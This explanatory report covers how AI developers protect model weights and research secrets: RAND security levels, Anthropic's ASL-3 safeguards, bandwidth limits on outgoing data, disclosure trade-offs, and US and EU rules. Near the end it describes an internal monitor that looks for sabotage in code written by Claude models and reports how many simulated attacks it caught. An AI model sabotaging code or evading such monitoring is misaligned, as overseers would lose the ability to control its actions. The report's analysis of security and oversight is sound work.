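Weights are relatively easy to protect because the file is large and a company can keep it in a few places. Research secrets are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who learned the latest techniques could therefore skip years of work.

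The report lists 44 attack routes, and the experts rated those that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A researcher can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation at a conference, which a firewall won't prevent, or someone can read it off a screen.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means few people know the whole of anything important. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five "insight security levels" to match the five classes of attack. The lowest two are mostly normal good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information and a programme for spotting disloyal staff. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated, shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to hurt productivity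 more than weight security does, because they affect so much of the working day.

An organisation can aim for different levels for its weights and its secrets, such as level 4 and level 2 respectively. But the two are connected, because stolen weights reveal some of the techniques behind them, and a thief with the techniques and enough computing power could train a similar model without stealing any weights.

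### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In May 2025 Anthropic applied an attacker-based standard to its new model, Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the safeguards. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but adopted them as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out.

Anthropic was worried about a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore set out to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and states that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with state-level resources, because it reasoned that such a model would not meaningfully increase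 their ability to do harm.

This reasoning has a weakness, because a thief can copy weights and pass them on. A state that stole the weights but had no use for the model's advice about weapons might still sell them, leak them or lose them to another thief. The weights could then reach the groups that Anthropic wanted to stop.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excludes employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. It covers "basic" insiders, who have no such access. Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month the standard took effect. Until then the text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. RAND's SL3 has no such exception for employees with access, so ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 on this point, despite the similar name.

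Anthropic considered six attack routes: employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud systems, expanding limited access into wider access, and removing the data itself. It added more than 100 new controls.

A hypothetical attack shows how the main safeguards work together. A criminal sends an engineer a file containing malware. Company laptops run only approved software, so simple malware fails. Suppose the criminal steals the engineer's password anyway. Access to the model weights also requires a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. The criminal might then try to alter the code that protects the weights, but changes to that code must be cryptographically signed, and some need additional reviews. If all these safeguards fail, a limit on outgoing data slows the copying of the weights.

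Two-party approval works only if an attacker can't easily impersonate both parties, as the LiteLLM intruder could with two engineers' tokens. Anthropic's physical keys make impersonation harder because nobody can copy them over the internet.

Anthropic had expected to need between 5% and 10% of its employees in security, and reported 5.2% in "security and security-adjacent roles". This figure is a sign of effort but provides little evidence about which attackers would fail. The company acknowledged that it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. It did not say how many there were, which an outsider would need to know because one badly chosen exception can undo a good control.

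### Why a limit on outgoing data helps

Anthropic described most of its controls as established good practice, but called the limit on outgoing data more experimental. The limit slows the copying of model weights, since copying time is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. A model with 2 terabytes of weights takes about 23 days to copy at 1 megabyte a second, but less than 6 hours at 100 megabytes a second.

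A security team has many more chances to notice an unusual flow of data during a theft that takes 23 days than during one that takes six hours and could be over in one night. The model's size therefore helps the defender, even if the attacker has already broken through every other defence.

The attacker could compress the weights first. A version a quarter of the size might perform somewhat worse, but at 1 megabyte a second the attacker could copy it out in about six days. So a developer should base the limit on the size of the smallest copy that would still be dangerous, and apply it to all outgoing connections combined.

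A limit of this kind does almost nothing to protect research secrets. A ten-page description of a training method might be 50 kilobytes, and an attacker could send it out in a twentieth of a second.

Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How disruptive they are probably depends partly on the work. At about six bytes a word, a limit of 1 megabyte a second allows around 170,000 words a second, which is plenty for researchers reading a model's answers, but training a model across several sites needs far more.

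### Other developers and the EU code

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, objected in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that SL2 would not protect a model against crime syndicates or insiders.

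OpenAI's framework of the same year had two tiers of dangerous capability, High and Critical, with stricter requirements for Critical models. Nevo complained that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

Three companies faced a similar danger, the use of a model to make weapons, and came to different conclusions about security. Anthropic aimed to stop organised crime, Google DeepMind recommended a security level that stops mainly opportunists, and OpenAI, on Nevo's reading, did not commit to a level. RAND expected this kind of divergence when developers define their own requirements.

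The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, requires developers that sign it to define a "security goal" specifying the attackers their safeguards should stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside groups and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must take account of what the developer's models can do. Whether it also covers foreign intelligence services depends largely on whether the developer expects them to attack, and a developer that wants to avoid paying for SL4 has an incentive to conclude that they won't.

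### Why Anthropic stopped listing controls

Anthropic's early policies required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, changed this for future models. The company had found specific lists of controls "overly rigid". It now prefers to state which attackers a developer should address, and to ask for a strong argument that the developer's safeguards keep the risk from them low. This brings the policy close to an assurance case.

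Security moves quickly, so the change can help a company avoid wasting effort on a control that no longer matters. But lists are easier for outsiders to check, because finding out whether a company has two-party approval is much easier than judging whether its argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like.

The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for two kinds of model. The first could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the second could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. For the first kind, Anthropic itself promises protections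 at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises to log and analyse all its critical development work and to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, two of which it has begun.

Anthropic (2026) said it had managed ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but that higher protections might be impossible without collective action. To illustrate the difficulty, it quoted RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible". This supports the claim less than it seems to, because the level in Anthropic's recommendations is SL4, which RAND expected to require large sacrifices of productivity and convenience but did not call impossible.

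The better argument is Anthropic's fear that if one developer stopped to build strong protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Theft is a further reason to think that one company can't solve the problem, because a thief who wants a model with a certain ability can steal it from whichever developer guards it worst. SL4 at one company therefore achieves much less if a rival with a similar model stays at SL2.

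Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that the collective action problem is real. They point out that the old policy created a perverse incentive not to announce reaching a threshold, because the company would then have to adopt very costly safeguards. They also note that the old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its strong protections if competitors did less. The new policy starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit this than to maintain a promise the company would not keep, but they worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic as the excuse.

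### The case for starting early

SL5 includes measures that no company can buy at short notice. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, security specialists and data centre operators, published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. The draft concentrates on the measures that take years to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST's catalogue of controls, so an organisation that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

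The additions include secure rooms and new chip features. Anyone who works with the protected network must do so in a sealed, shielded room, normally windowless, with a pair of interlocking doors at the entrance. An AI chip should prevent even the computer that contains it from reading the weights, in case an attacker controls that computer, but current commercial chips don't fully do this. New hardware features take years to develop, and a customer can influence them only while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

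Only people with the highest level of vetting may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. A company also needs years to build a vetting system and a vetted workforce.

The aim is to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could have it running within six months of deciding to use it. Suppose that building everything from scratch takes three years, and that a developer realises a year in advance that it will have a model valuable enough for a state to make attacking it a top priority. If the developer starts then, the model will spend two years without adequate protection. If it has already finished the slow parts and needs only six months for the rest, it will be ready in time.

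Nevo adds that preparing this way does not itself slow AI research, because the developer can delay the restrictions until it needs them. The Institute for Security and Technology gives a reason to hurry in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, as it thinks AI on its current path will probably reach the thresholds for automated AI research before anyone achieves SL5. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company approaching those thresholds as the main case for SL5, since a model that can speed up AI research would be extremely valuable to a rival state.

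Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions in funding, and suggests starting with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. If chips or training methods change a lot in the meantime, some of the early work will be wasted.

### Cost, speed and feasibility

The objection about cost is partly about who pays. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while benefits such as greater national security go to society. Nevo makes a similar point and adds that a developer that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage. Both conclude that the government should contribute, for example through co-funding or shared facilities. Government funding would correct the incentives, but it wouldn't show that SL5 is worth the money. Taxpayers can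 reasonably ask for an estimate of the benefit, which would require the same uncertain expected-loss calculation.

Strong security also slows research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, because all code there must first be tested and signed. Data transfers above the outgoing limit would have to be made on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

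Supporters reply that good tools reduce the conflict. If researchers can run experiments on a model through a restricted interface, most never need direct access to the weights. The draft standard also lets them try code quickly in a separate part of the isolated network. Anthropic reported that its new code-review rules did not significantly slow its engineers. But this is a company's account of its own work, and it concerns ASL-3, so it is weak evidence of how researchers would cope with SL4 or SL5.

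It is also unclear whether the highest levels would work. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the highest levels ranged from thinking that the SL3 safeguards were enough against everyone to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can keep out a foreign state's agents, whether software can reliably detect malicious content in outside data, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state.

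The usual reply, that imperfect protection is still useful, is correct. An organisation that aims for SL5 and fails will still stop criminals and many states, and will make other attackers spend more. But the purpose of this method is to name the attackers who must fail. If OC5 attackers would get in anyway, the money spent on moving from SL4 to SL5 has not achieved its purpose.

Theft hardly matters once a developer has published a model's weights, and RAND accepts that securing individual copies then has no value. The EU code goes further and exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one. Defenders of strong security can fairly answer that a developer needs to keep the weights safe while it is still deciding whether to publish, and that the decision should depend on how dangerous the model is. It is harder for them to answer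 the objection that if another company will publish an equally dangerous model in six months, even perfect security helps for only six months.

### Evidence that would decide between the two methods

The choice is easy for most projects. The hospital can roughly estimate its possible losses, and its likely attackers' habits are fairly well known, so it should start from a baseline and calculate. Naming the attackers would still help it check for gaps, but nobody would ask it to reach SL4. The methods give different answers mainly for the largest developers, and that disagreement depends on facts that people could in principle find out.

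One question is whether a stolen model would enable a catastrophe. If it would not, the expected loss is an ordinary commercial one, and the case for planning against state attackers is much weaker. Anthropic has supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but the results remain ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

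Another is how often each class of attacker tries to steal weights, and how often it succeeds. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. But many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Developers who estimate the probability from published incidents will therefore tend to spend too little on security. If governments shared reliable figures with developers, the expected-loss method would become much more usable for these attacks.

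Tests could show whether the levels provide the protection RAND says they do. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military teams attack important AI systems using secret software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. If the same team often succeeded against SL3 systems but rarely against SL4 systems, a developer worried about states would have good reason to pay for SL4. If it often succeeded against both, the extra money spent on SL4 would be wasted, but the experts who think SL3 is enough would still be wrong. SL3 would look sufficient only if the team failed against both.

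Pilot facilities could also measure how much SL4 restrictions slow research. A developer could have two similar teams do the same research, one under the restrictions and one without, and compare how long they take. A 5% slowdown would make it hard to defend leaving a model that could cause a catastrophe at SL3, whereas a 50% slowdown would support Anthropic's view that the higher protections are very hard for one company to adopt alone.

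## How much to publish about security safeguards

Once a developer has chosen its safeguards, it has to decide what to tell outsiders about them. Customers, regulators and rival companies can't inspect its servers, so they know little beyond what it publishes, which attackers can also read.

A developer can publish its safeguards in detail, publish a summary and show the full version to regulators and reviewers, or disclose almost nothing. European rules and Anthropic's policy both take the second approach, but that leaves open which details belong in the summary.

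### Three positions

Academic researchers tend to favour detailed publication. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, and a developer can gain points only by revealing more. The index covers much more than security, but the case for openness applies to security too. If a company keeps a safeguard secret, only its own staff and its attackers will examine it. Other defenders can also learn from what a company publishes, as they could from LiteLLM's account of how its attacker got in. A specific public statement is also easier to enforce than a vague one. If a company announces that two people must approve every request for its model weights, any employee who sees one person approve a request alone knows that the announcement is false.

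The middle position is to give regulators more detail than the public, because a regulator's engineer can use information such as a firewall's settings, while a member of the public can do little with it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) therefore asks developers to send the full report on a model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and to publish only a summary.

Anthropic has a private version of this arrangement. It gives an outside reviewer a nearly unredacted copy of its risk report and asks for a public commentary within 30 days. The reviewer can't reveal confidential passages, but has to judge whether the company's stated reasons for withholding them are sound and whether any of the passages matter to a disagreement with the company. Readers can therefore learn that a withheld passage affects the conclusion without seeing the passage itself.

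This works only if the reviewers are competent and independent. Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations do such work yet. It selects the reviewers itself. But since April 2026, according to its list of policy changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, has had the power to approve the selection. The company also promises a full review only for a report that both covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and omits so much that an outside reader couldn't judge its conclusions.

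Military and intelligence organisations usually disclose almost nothing. Few people defend this as a general rule for AI companies, but some companies come close to it in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave five of nine developers a D or D- for how well they share information of all kinds.

Companies have reason to stay silent about their safeguards, because they can't take back a published fact and attackers can combine facts that are of little use separately. For example, a job advertisement may name a company's firewall product, and a security report may reveal that this firewall protects the model weights. But a company with bad safeguards gains even more from silence than a company with good ones, and outsiders can't tell the two apart if both stay silent. A sensible customer will treat silence as a bad sign, which gives the better-protected company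 a reason to publish something.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Supporters of openness often cite the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, has to stay hidden. An enemy can capture the equipment or bribe a clerk, and an army can replace a key in minutes but needs years to replace a design.

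Modern cryptographers follow this principle by publishing their ciphers and inviting attacks. NIST chose the current American encryption standard through an open competition, in which specialists from many countries spent years trying to break one another's designs. Some safeguards at AI companies also remain effective when attackers know how they work. For example, an attacker who knows exactly how a physical security key works still has to get hold of one.

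But Kerckhoffs was giving advice about design, and a developer can design safeguards on the assumption that attackers will learn everything about them without publishing the details. The principle also fits badly when the safeguard is itself a secret. Anthropic's 2024 list of planned measures included decoys, such as fake model weights, which help the security team detect an intruder. Announcing that decoys exist does little harm and may do some good, because a thief then has to wonder whether a stolen file is real, but publishing a list of the fake files would make them useless.

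Free expert review is also less likely for a company than for a cipher. Cryptographers study the leading ciphers because they are widely used. Far fewer experts will study one company's network, and testing it without permission is usually illegal. Outside scrutiny therefore improves general methods, such as software signing, much more than it improves one company's arrangements.

### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

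In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why experts disagree about secrecy. Computer scientists held that hiding how a system works does not make it secure, while the military held that disclosure helps the enemy. Swire argued that each side was right about its own circumstances, because disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, and the size of each effect varies from case to case.

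Swire argues that the value of a hidden defence depends on how well it works the first time, how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, whether they share what they learn, and how easily the defender can change it. A pit covered with leaves works well against the first soldiers to arrive, but badly against people who can keep coming back and tell others where it is, unless the defender keeps moving it. Most attacks on computers involve repeated attempts, because an attacker can probe a firewall all day with almost no effort. Attackers therefore soon discover hidden defences, so the defender gives away little by publishing them.

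The same reasoning leads to different advice depending on which of RAND's classes the attacker belongs to. Opportunists attack everyone and share techniques, so a safeguard won't stay secret from them for long. A top-priority state operation may take years to prepare and depend on a single attempt. That case is closer to the covered pit, and a hidden sensor could expose the operation. A developer aiming for SL5 therefore has better reasons to withhold details than a hospital does. But states are also the best at discovering secrets, so hiding a detail from the public may not hide it from them.

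### An approval rule, a list of exceptions and an unpatched flaw

A developer that requires two people to approve access to its weights should publish the rule. Attackers probably expect it, and they would discover it on their first attempt. Publishing it may deter some of them, since someone who planned to bribe one employee would have to bribe two. It also lets other developers copy the rule and staff report breaches of it. The rule still works when attackers know about it, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The developer should not publish the names of the people who can approve requests, since they would mainly help someone who wanted to blackmail those people.

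A list of known exceptions is harder to judge. Suppose that 300 accounts can request the weights and that three of them, which run automatic backups, skip the second approval. Each time an attacker takes over an account, there is a 10% chance that the security team notices. With the list, the attacker goes straight to an exempt account and has a 90% chance of success. Without it, the attacker has to try accounts at random, and has only about an 8% chance of reaching an exempt one before anybody notices. (The figures are invented.)

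The developer shouldn't publish this list. But it needs to tell outsiders that exceptions exist, because otherwise its claim that two people approve every request would be false. It could publish the number, three accounts out of 300, and give the list to a reviewer. Even a short description can be risky. If the developer revealed that the exempt accounts run backups, and it had only ten backup accounts, the attacker's chance would rise to about 76%. Kerckhoffs's principle also suggests that a safeguard is weak if it depends on hiding such a list, and that the developer should try to remove the exceptions.

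An AI project should keep an unpatched flaw secret while it works on the repair, because attackers could use the information immediately and the public couldn't fix anything. But if other organisations run the same software, silence leaves them exposed, so the usual practice is to tell the software's maker privately, agree on a deadline and publish the details once a fix is available. Without a deadline, the maker would feel little pressure to repair a flaw that isn't public.

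According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU code requires developers' rules to let outside evaluators who find problems in a model publish within 30 business days, unless concerns about systemic risk justify a longer delay. A developer can also publish how many serious flaws it has yet to fix and how long repairs usually take, which helps customers much more than attackers.

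### What a useful report contains

A useful public report begins by stating which models and sites it covers and the date when its description was accurate. It names the attackers the developer tried to stop and those it did not try to stop. It then describes the safeguards at each stage of the lifecycle, because readers can't learn how training data is protected from poisoning if the report covers only stolen weights.

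Readers need to know whether each safeguard is operating or only planned. In its 2024 list, for example, Anthropic described the measures as ones it planned to implement and added that many were already in place, but it didn't say which. Readers couldn't tell whether the fake weights on the list existed yet.

The report should also give the number of exceptions and the results of tests. Many companies state that they carry out regular penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, but this shows only that the tests took place. Suppose the hospital wrote instead that two outside testers, starting with an ordinary employee's login, spent ten days trying to copy its chest-scan model, and that they reached the storage server once, through an old backup account that the hospital has since closed. Readers would learn how strong the attack was, what failed and what the hospital did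 about it, and attackers could not use the account because it is closed.

The developer can use the tests and exceptions to state the residual risk and who accepted it. It should list what has changed since the last report, because readers can easily miss the removal of a safeguard if nobody mentions it. It should name any outside reviewers and describe what they saw. It should also mark each redaction where it occurs and give the reason, because readers otherwise can't tell an omitted safeguard from one that doesn't exist.

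A hospital could fit all this on two pages.

### Anthropic's February 2026 appendix

The appendix on model weights in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is only about two pages long. It covers the models Anthropic protects under its ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic lists ten "notable" controls and explains the purpose of each. Four also appear in its 2025 account of ASL-3: physical login keys, approved software, a second employee's approval and the limit on outgoing data. Three more make stolen passwords and logins less useful. Only company-approved devices can log in to systems that hold the weights, privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks. Barriers between systems make it harder for an intruder in one to move to another, and central monitoring looks for unusual activity. The last control stops anyone from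 saving the weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

The table compares the appendix with the contents of a useful report.

| A useful report gives | Anthropic's appendix |
|---|---|
| Scope and date | Weights under ASL-3 protection, February 2026 |
| Attackers | Names those included and excluded |
| Safeguards at each lifecycle stage | Covers only the theft of weights |
| Planned or operating | Describes the ten controls as operating and leaves plans to a separate roadmap |
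| Exceptions | None |
| Test results | None |
| Residual risk | Admits that it can't yet stop the excluded attackers, but gives no estimate for the others |
| Changes | None, though another part of the report covers changes |
| Reviewers | None |
| Redactions | Marks one and gives public safety as the reason |

The appendix does well on purpose and scope. Anthropic admits that stopping sophisticated insiders, or states using new kinds of attack, would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The marked redaction concerns the second employee's approval, so Anthropic disclosed that the rule exists but withheld some detail about it, much as Swire's reasoning recommends. It withheld the whole of the preceding appendix, including its title, also for public safety, so readers can tell that something is missing but not what it is about.

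Some of the wording is ambiguous. Anthropic states that it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which is weaker than reporting that an auditor has certified the systems that hold the weights. Its description of the attackers also varies. In one appendix it excludes only state programmes that specifically target the company. In the appendix on weights it says the protections are aimed at "non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders", so it is unclear whether they should stop a state's untargeted attacks. In 2025 the company reported adding more than 100 controls, so the ten it describes are its own selection.

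The most serious gap is the lack of exceptions and test results. Without them, a reader knows what the controls are for but not whether they work. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic shows that it can publish this kind of evidence when it describes an AI monitor that looks for signs of sabotage in code its Claude models write inside the company. The monitor checks at least a tenth of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and a small minority have opted out. In one test, it caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. Anthropic also concedes that most users let Claude change code without checking each change.

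It could do something similar for the weights, for example by reporting that testers who started with a stolen password failed to reach them in nine exercises out of ten, without explaining how they succeeded in the tenth. This figure would help attackers very little and would be more informative than a list of ten more controls.

### What California and New York require

California and New York have passed similar laws on the largest developers. The laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The hospital is far below both limits.

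The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. Unreleased weights are the only asset the law names, so a developer doesn't have to describe how it protects training data or research secrets. When releasing a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

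The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. The California Legislature's analysis called it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer with weak safeguards may therefore be within the law if it describes them honestly.

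California lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They do not have to send that text to the state, so perhaps nobody outside the company will ever check whether a redaction was necessary unless an investigator asks for the text.

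Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days. The definition includes theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovers a theft before anyone is harmed may not have to report it. The public can't request the incident reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

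New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026 that replaced most of its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law, including its redaction rights and narrow definition of an incident.

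One difference is that New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, including the security of weights, though nobody yet knows how much detail will be enough. Another is that developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The law also creates an office that can write further rules, which could require developers to publish more or to send the office their frameworks. Violations, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, can bring fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

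That last rule makes published promises more reliable, but it also gives a developer a reason to promise less. A company risks a fine for a single exception if it commits to two-party approval for every request, but risks very little if it commits to "appropriate access controls". The phrase "in detail" should limit this vagueness if the state enforces it.

### Published summaries under the EU code

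According to the European Commission, the EU code of practice is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's power to enforce these parts of the Act was due to begin on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

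A developer that signs must give the AI Office its full report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, removing only what national security law requires it to remove. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore sees much more than a regulator in California would.

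The public may see less, because developers have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, certain existing models. A published summary must include a high-level description of the security measures, but the developer can remove anything that would weaken those measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's rules, the code's provision on public summaries does not require the developer to mark or explain what it removed.

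Under the code, developers also have five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody has died.

A developer can meet rules like these with a document that gives little information. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, with colour-coded passages that match the EU code and the California law. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a developer can describe its safeguards in the required form without those safeguards being sufficient.

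### Federal attempts to override state law

The American rules may change. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court.

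Congress could override state AI laws directly, and members of both chambers have drafted bills to do so. The House draft, from a Republican and a Democrat, would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

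Neither had become law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Democrats' victory in the November elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. A federal law that gave a regulator the full reports would reveal more about security than California's does, while one that only cancelled the state laws would leave security disclosure in America largely voluntary.

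### What the transparency indices measure

Two regular comparisons show how much companies disclose in general, though neither gives a separate overall score for security. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company one point for each of 100 indicators that its disclosures satisfy. In the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

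The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). The two averages aren't directly comparable, so the fall doesn't show that companies became more secretive. The researchers changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The wide gap between companies is more informative. The researchers concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and little on industry-wide incentives. They published this just before California's law took effect, so the next edition may show whether a legal duty makes companies more transparent.

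The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also grades companies on more than disclosure. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the institute's summer 2026 index uses evidence available up to 3 June and has 37 indicators in six areas, including how companies assess risk and govern themselves. Expert reviewers grade this evidence on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

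| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

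The three highest-ranked companies all did better on information sharing than overall. A company can therefore be fairly open about practices that the reviewers consider mediocre.

The first index counts disclosures, and the second records experts' judgement of a company's practices. Neither tests the safeguards themselves, for example by trying to steal a model. A company with excellent safeguards would do badly on both if it published nothing about them, and a company with a thorough published framework might do well even if it had forgotten to revoke an exposed key. eWeek recommends the Institute's scores for comparing how vendors govern themselves, but notes that they do not certify how safely a model performs. A hospital choosing a supplier could use the scores to find companies that are likely to answer questions, and then ask those companies for their test results.

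## How an assurance case shows that safeguards are sufficient

A customer who obtains a supplier's test results still has to work out what they prove. Suppose a supplier tells a hospital that it encrypts its model weights, keeps access logs and requires a second person's approval for every copy. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not if they steal the login of an engineer whose computer decrypts the weights. Logs help only if someone reads them in time. The hospital can't tell from the list alone whether the safeguards cover every way of stealing the weights or all protect against the same one.

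Supporters of assurance cases think outsiders need the supplier's reasoning as well as its list of safeguards. British safety regulators reached this view after a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957. According to Habli and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, as part of a move from rules that prescribed measures to rules that set goals. Operators could choose how to meet the goals, because they knew their plants best and detailed rules tended to lag behind the technology, but they had to show that their choices worked.

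Anthropic made a similar move in 2026 when it stopped listing required controls for future models. Outsiders now depend more on the company's argument, although an assurance case normally still includes a list of controls.

### Two ways of drawing an argument

An assurance case can be written in prose, but long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers usually draw them as diagrams. The two main notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

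CAE comes from a safety case manual that Adelard, a British consultancy, published with funding from the nuclear industry. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. The hospital claims that only six engineers can copy its chest-scan model, and the rule behind this claim is that the weights exist only on one server. Once the hospital writes this rule down, a reviewer can ask about backups, since a backup is a second copy.

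GSN, the notation developed at York, has different names for the same elements and separate symbols for the setting and the assumptions.

| Role in the case | CAE | GSN | Hospital's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital wants to show | Claim | Goal | Only six engineers can copy the weights |
| Why the support is enough | Argument | Strategy | The weights are on one server, which accepts only listed accounts |
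| The facts | Evidence | Solution | Account list, access logs, outside test |
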